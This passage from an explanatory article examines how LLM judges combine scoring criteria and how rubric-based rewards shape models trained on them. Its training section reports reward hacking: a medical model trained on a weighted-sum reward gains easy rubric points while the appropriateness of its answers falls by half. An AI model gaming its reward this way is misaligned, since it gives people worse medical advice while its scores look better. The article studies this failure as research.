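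| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 7–10% | 10–13% | 87–91% |

The explained share for the recruiters in Zhang and colleagues' study of job interviews was 87%. Human raters probably adjust their scores to agree with one another more than these judges did.

The judges barely distinguished between the criteria. In one comparison, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above .93, so the five supposedly separate scores were nearly interchangeable. The judges gave all six scores in a single reply, which makes a halo effect more likely. When Feuer and colleagues asked for the scores one criterion at a time, the scores changed a great deal but the ranking of the models did not.

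The instructions could account for some of the unexplained variance, because the judges were told to consider how much each criterion should matter for the kind of question, whereas the regression used the same weights for every question. Suppose a judge follows only correctness on half the questions and only style on the other half. If the two scores are uncorrelated, a weighted sum explains only half the variance in the verdicts, even though the judge followed its instructions. If the scores correlate .93, the weighted sum explains over 96%, because the judge's choice between them hardly matters. Shifting weights can therefore explain the large residuals only if the criteria differ much more on individual answers than those correlations suggest. The same is true of interactions between criteria, which depend on answers being good in one respect and poor in another.

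### Insight, hidden criteria or noise

Some of the residual in Feuer and colleagues' data looks like avoidable error. Letting the two open models reason before answering brought their verdicts closer to their own criterion scores, and when software could not find a score in a judge's reply, it recorded "no preference". The residual also nearly vanished once the benchmark combined the verdicts on all questions into a ranking, where a weighted sum of the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance. Feuer and colleagues argue that the ranking method hides uncertainty. The residual would also shrink this way if much of it were noise that cancels out over hundreds of questions. If the overall verdicts reflected extra insight into which models are better, that insight should still appear in the ranking's residual, unless it had already influenced the criterion scores. However, a leaderboard has far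 fewer entries than there are verdicts, so five scores can fit it more easily.

Random variation is smaller in some other judges. Sunkavalli had 12 models, including several versions of Claude, Amazon's Nova and Meta's Llama, score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times each. Differences between repeated scores by the same judge made up only 7.8% of the variance. Another 14.3% came from stable disagreements between judges about particular essays, and 16.7% from some judges being stricter than others. Scoring an essay out of 1,000 is a different task from comparing two answers, but the result suggests that an LLM judge can differ from other judges about a particular text in a way that recurs when it scores the text again.

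An opinion that recurs across judgements is not necessarily accurate. In the same study, every judge's scores correlated between .47 and .56 with the human scores. Averaging repeated scores made a judge more consistent, but it was still less accurate than a second trained rater on three of the four English essay tasks with two human raters.

The opinions may come from criteria that nobody listed. In *The Silent Judge*, researchers attached labels to pairs of answers, for example saying that an expert or a language model had written one, or that one dated from 1950. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash relied on such labels without acknowledging it. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that LLM judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety, but a steady preference for style could not produce the residuals on Arena-Hard, because style was one of the five criteria and the regression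 would have given it a large weight.

A language model judge can agree with people and still rely on hidden criteria, since people may use the same ones. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) reports that methods that ignore the quality being judged reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

Feuer and colleagues' regression cannot show whether a judge's residual predicts anything outside the judge's ratings, such as whether an answer's factual claims are true. The 26% to 91% of the variance that the regression leaves unexplained is therefore not evidence of an emergent quality.

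### Training a model on the score

LLM judges also supply rewards for training other models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A reward model is any model that supplies these scores. Some reward models score several attributes, such as accuracy and tone, and combine the scores into one reward. Rubric rewards work the same way, but the attributes can change from question to question.

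Gunjal and colleagues used rewards of this kind to compare explicit and implicit aggregation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is now old, on medical or science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Two other models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, wrote the rubrics. The trained models then took HealthBench-1k, a set of 1,000 health questions with criteria for each answer, or GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test:

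| Reward | HealthBench-1k | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | .08 | .30 |
| One score, no rubric | .25 | .34 |
| Explicit, o3-mini's rubrics | .26 | .33 |
| Explicit, GPT-4o's rubrics | .30 | .30 |
| Implicit, o3-mini's rubrics | .31 | .39 |
| Implicit, GPT-4o's rubrics | .32 | .37 |
| One score, compared with a reference answer | .32 | .38 |

Implicit aggregation scored higher than explicit aggregation in all four comparisons, by .02 to .06. The science scores had standard deviations of .02 to .05 across repeated tests, so no single science comparison is decisive. The medical result is more striking because training on a single score produced better answers even as measured by HealthBench, whose score is a weighted sum of criteria.

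Gunjal and colleagues conclude that a judge balances the criteria for each question better than fixed weights do. That is plausible, but the judge could also have rewarded something missing from the rubric. In another experiment with implicit aggregation, removing the weights from the rubrics hardly changed the result (.376 without them and .372 with them), while replacing the question-specific criteria with four generic ones lowered it to .290. The choice of criteria mattered much more than their weights, much as Dawes found with random weights.

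*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how a weighted sum can go wrong in training. Its authors trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured two things. Coverage was the HealthBench score, which rewards meeting the detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness was the score on separate criteria that doctors had agreed on and the training had not used, such as whether an answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency care. A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged both:

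| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage and halved appropriateness. When someone wrote that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

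The reward encouraged this even before training began. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, adding a mention of a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model could therefore make up for a missing decision by adding easy points.

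In the grouped version, a set of related criteria counts only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose a group has three criteria worth 1 point each. Meeting one of them always adds 1 point to a plain sum, but in the group it adds 3 points if the answer also meets the other two, and nothing otherwise. If answers meet both of the others a quarter of the time, meeting the third adds 0.75 points on average. The group takes the value of its worst criterion, which is the extreme case of Birnbaum's configural weighting. But all-or-nothing scoring may not be essential, because a version with rewritten groups did about as well with partial credit (36.3).

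*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar reversal and attributed it to rubrics that omit important failures. The two explanations are compatible. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness by 8.9 points. Adding a clause naming a disqualifying failure, such as delaying urgent care, to each rewritten group raised it by another 2.3 points, though this further gain could be due to chance. For these medical questions, how the criteria were combined seems to have mattered more than what they omitted.

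No method of combining the criteria restored appropriateness to the level of the untrained model, but the results differed by subject. Training on a weighted sum improved appropriateness by 16 points in creative and other writing and lowered it by 11 points in science. In science, giving one overall score or grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 of those points, while rewriting the groups recovered 7.5.

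A weighted sum that reproduces human scores almost perfectly can still be a bad reward for training a model. Ordinary answers that give the right advice, which is the main criterion, also tend to meet the minor ones, so the sum ranks them well. Training changes the answers to raise their scores, and answers that meet every minor criterion but miss the main one can become common. The additive model of the imaginary judge of words and delivery also fitted worst in mismatched cases like these.

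### What an audit can find

The advantage of a fixed sum is that anyone can check it. A student can dispute a criterion, and a developer can see when an answer earned its reward from trivial points. The weights can still be misleading, because a criterion's influence also depends on how much its scores vary. A Korean essay rubric described in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) gives 10 of its 100 points for keeping spelling and similar errors below 1% of the word count. Every rating of an essay written by a language model gave it all 10 points. The criterion therefore did not separate these essays from one another, but it gave them all an advantage over essays by students who made more errors.

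Box-ticking is also a familiar problem with human examiners, whose checklists reward thoroughness and can penalise an experienced doctor for taking shortcuts. Adding more items would not help if each were another easy point. Grouping the criteria keeps most of the transparency, since a reader can see which group failed and why.

A language model that gives a single score can also explain it, but Kim and colleagues argue that such explanations often fail to reflect how the model reached the score. Xiong and colleagues' prompt makes the judge cite evidence before it scores. A teacher can check whether that evidence is in the essay, but not whether it determined the score. In AnalyticScore, by contrast, changing a label changes the total by a known amount.

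Even when the total is a fixed sum, it changes if the judge's criterion scores change. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared ten reasoning models and found that more detailed instructions could make judges much less lenient, usually without changing their accuracy much. In Sunkavalli's study, each essay's total was always the sum of five scores, yet replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average total by 133 points out of 1,000. A school that changed models between two exams could have mistaken this drop for a decline in its students' writing. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would have been enough to detect the shift.
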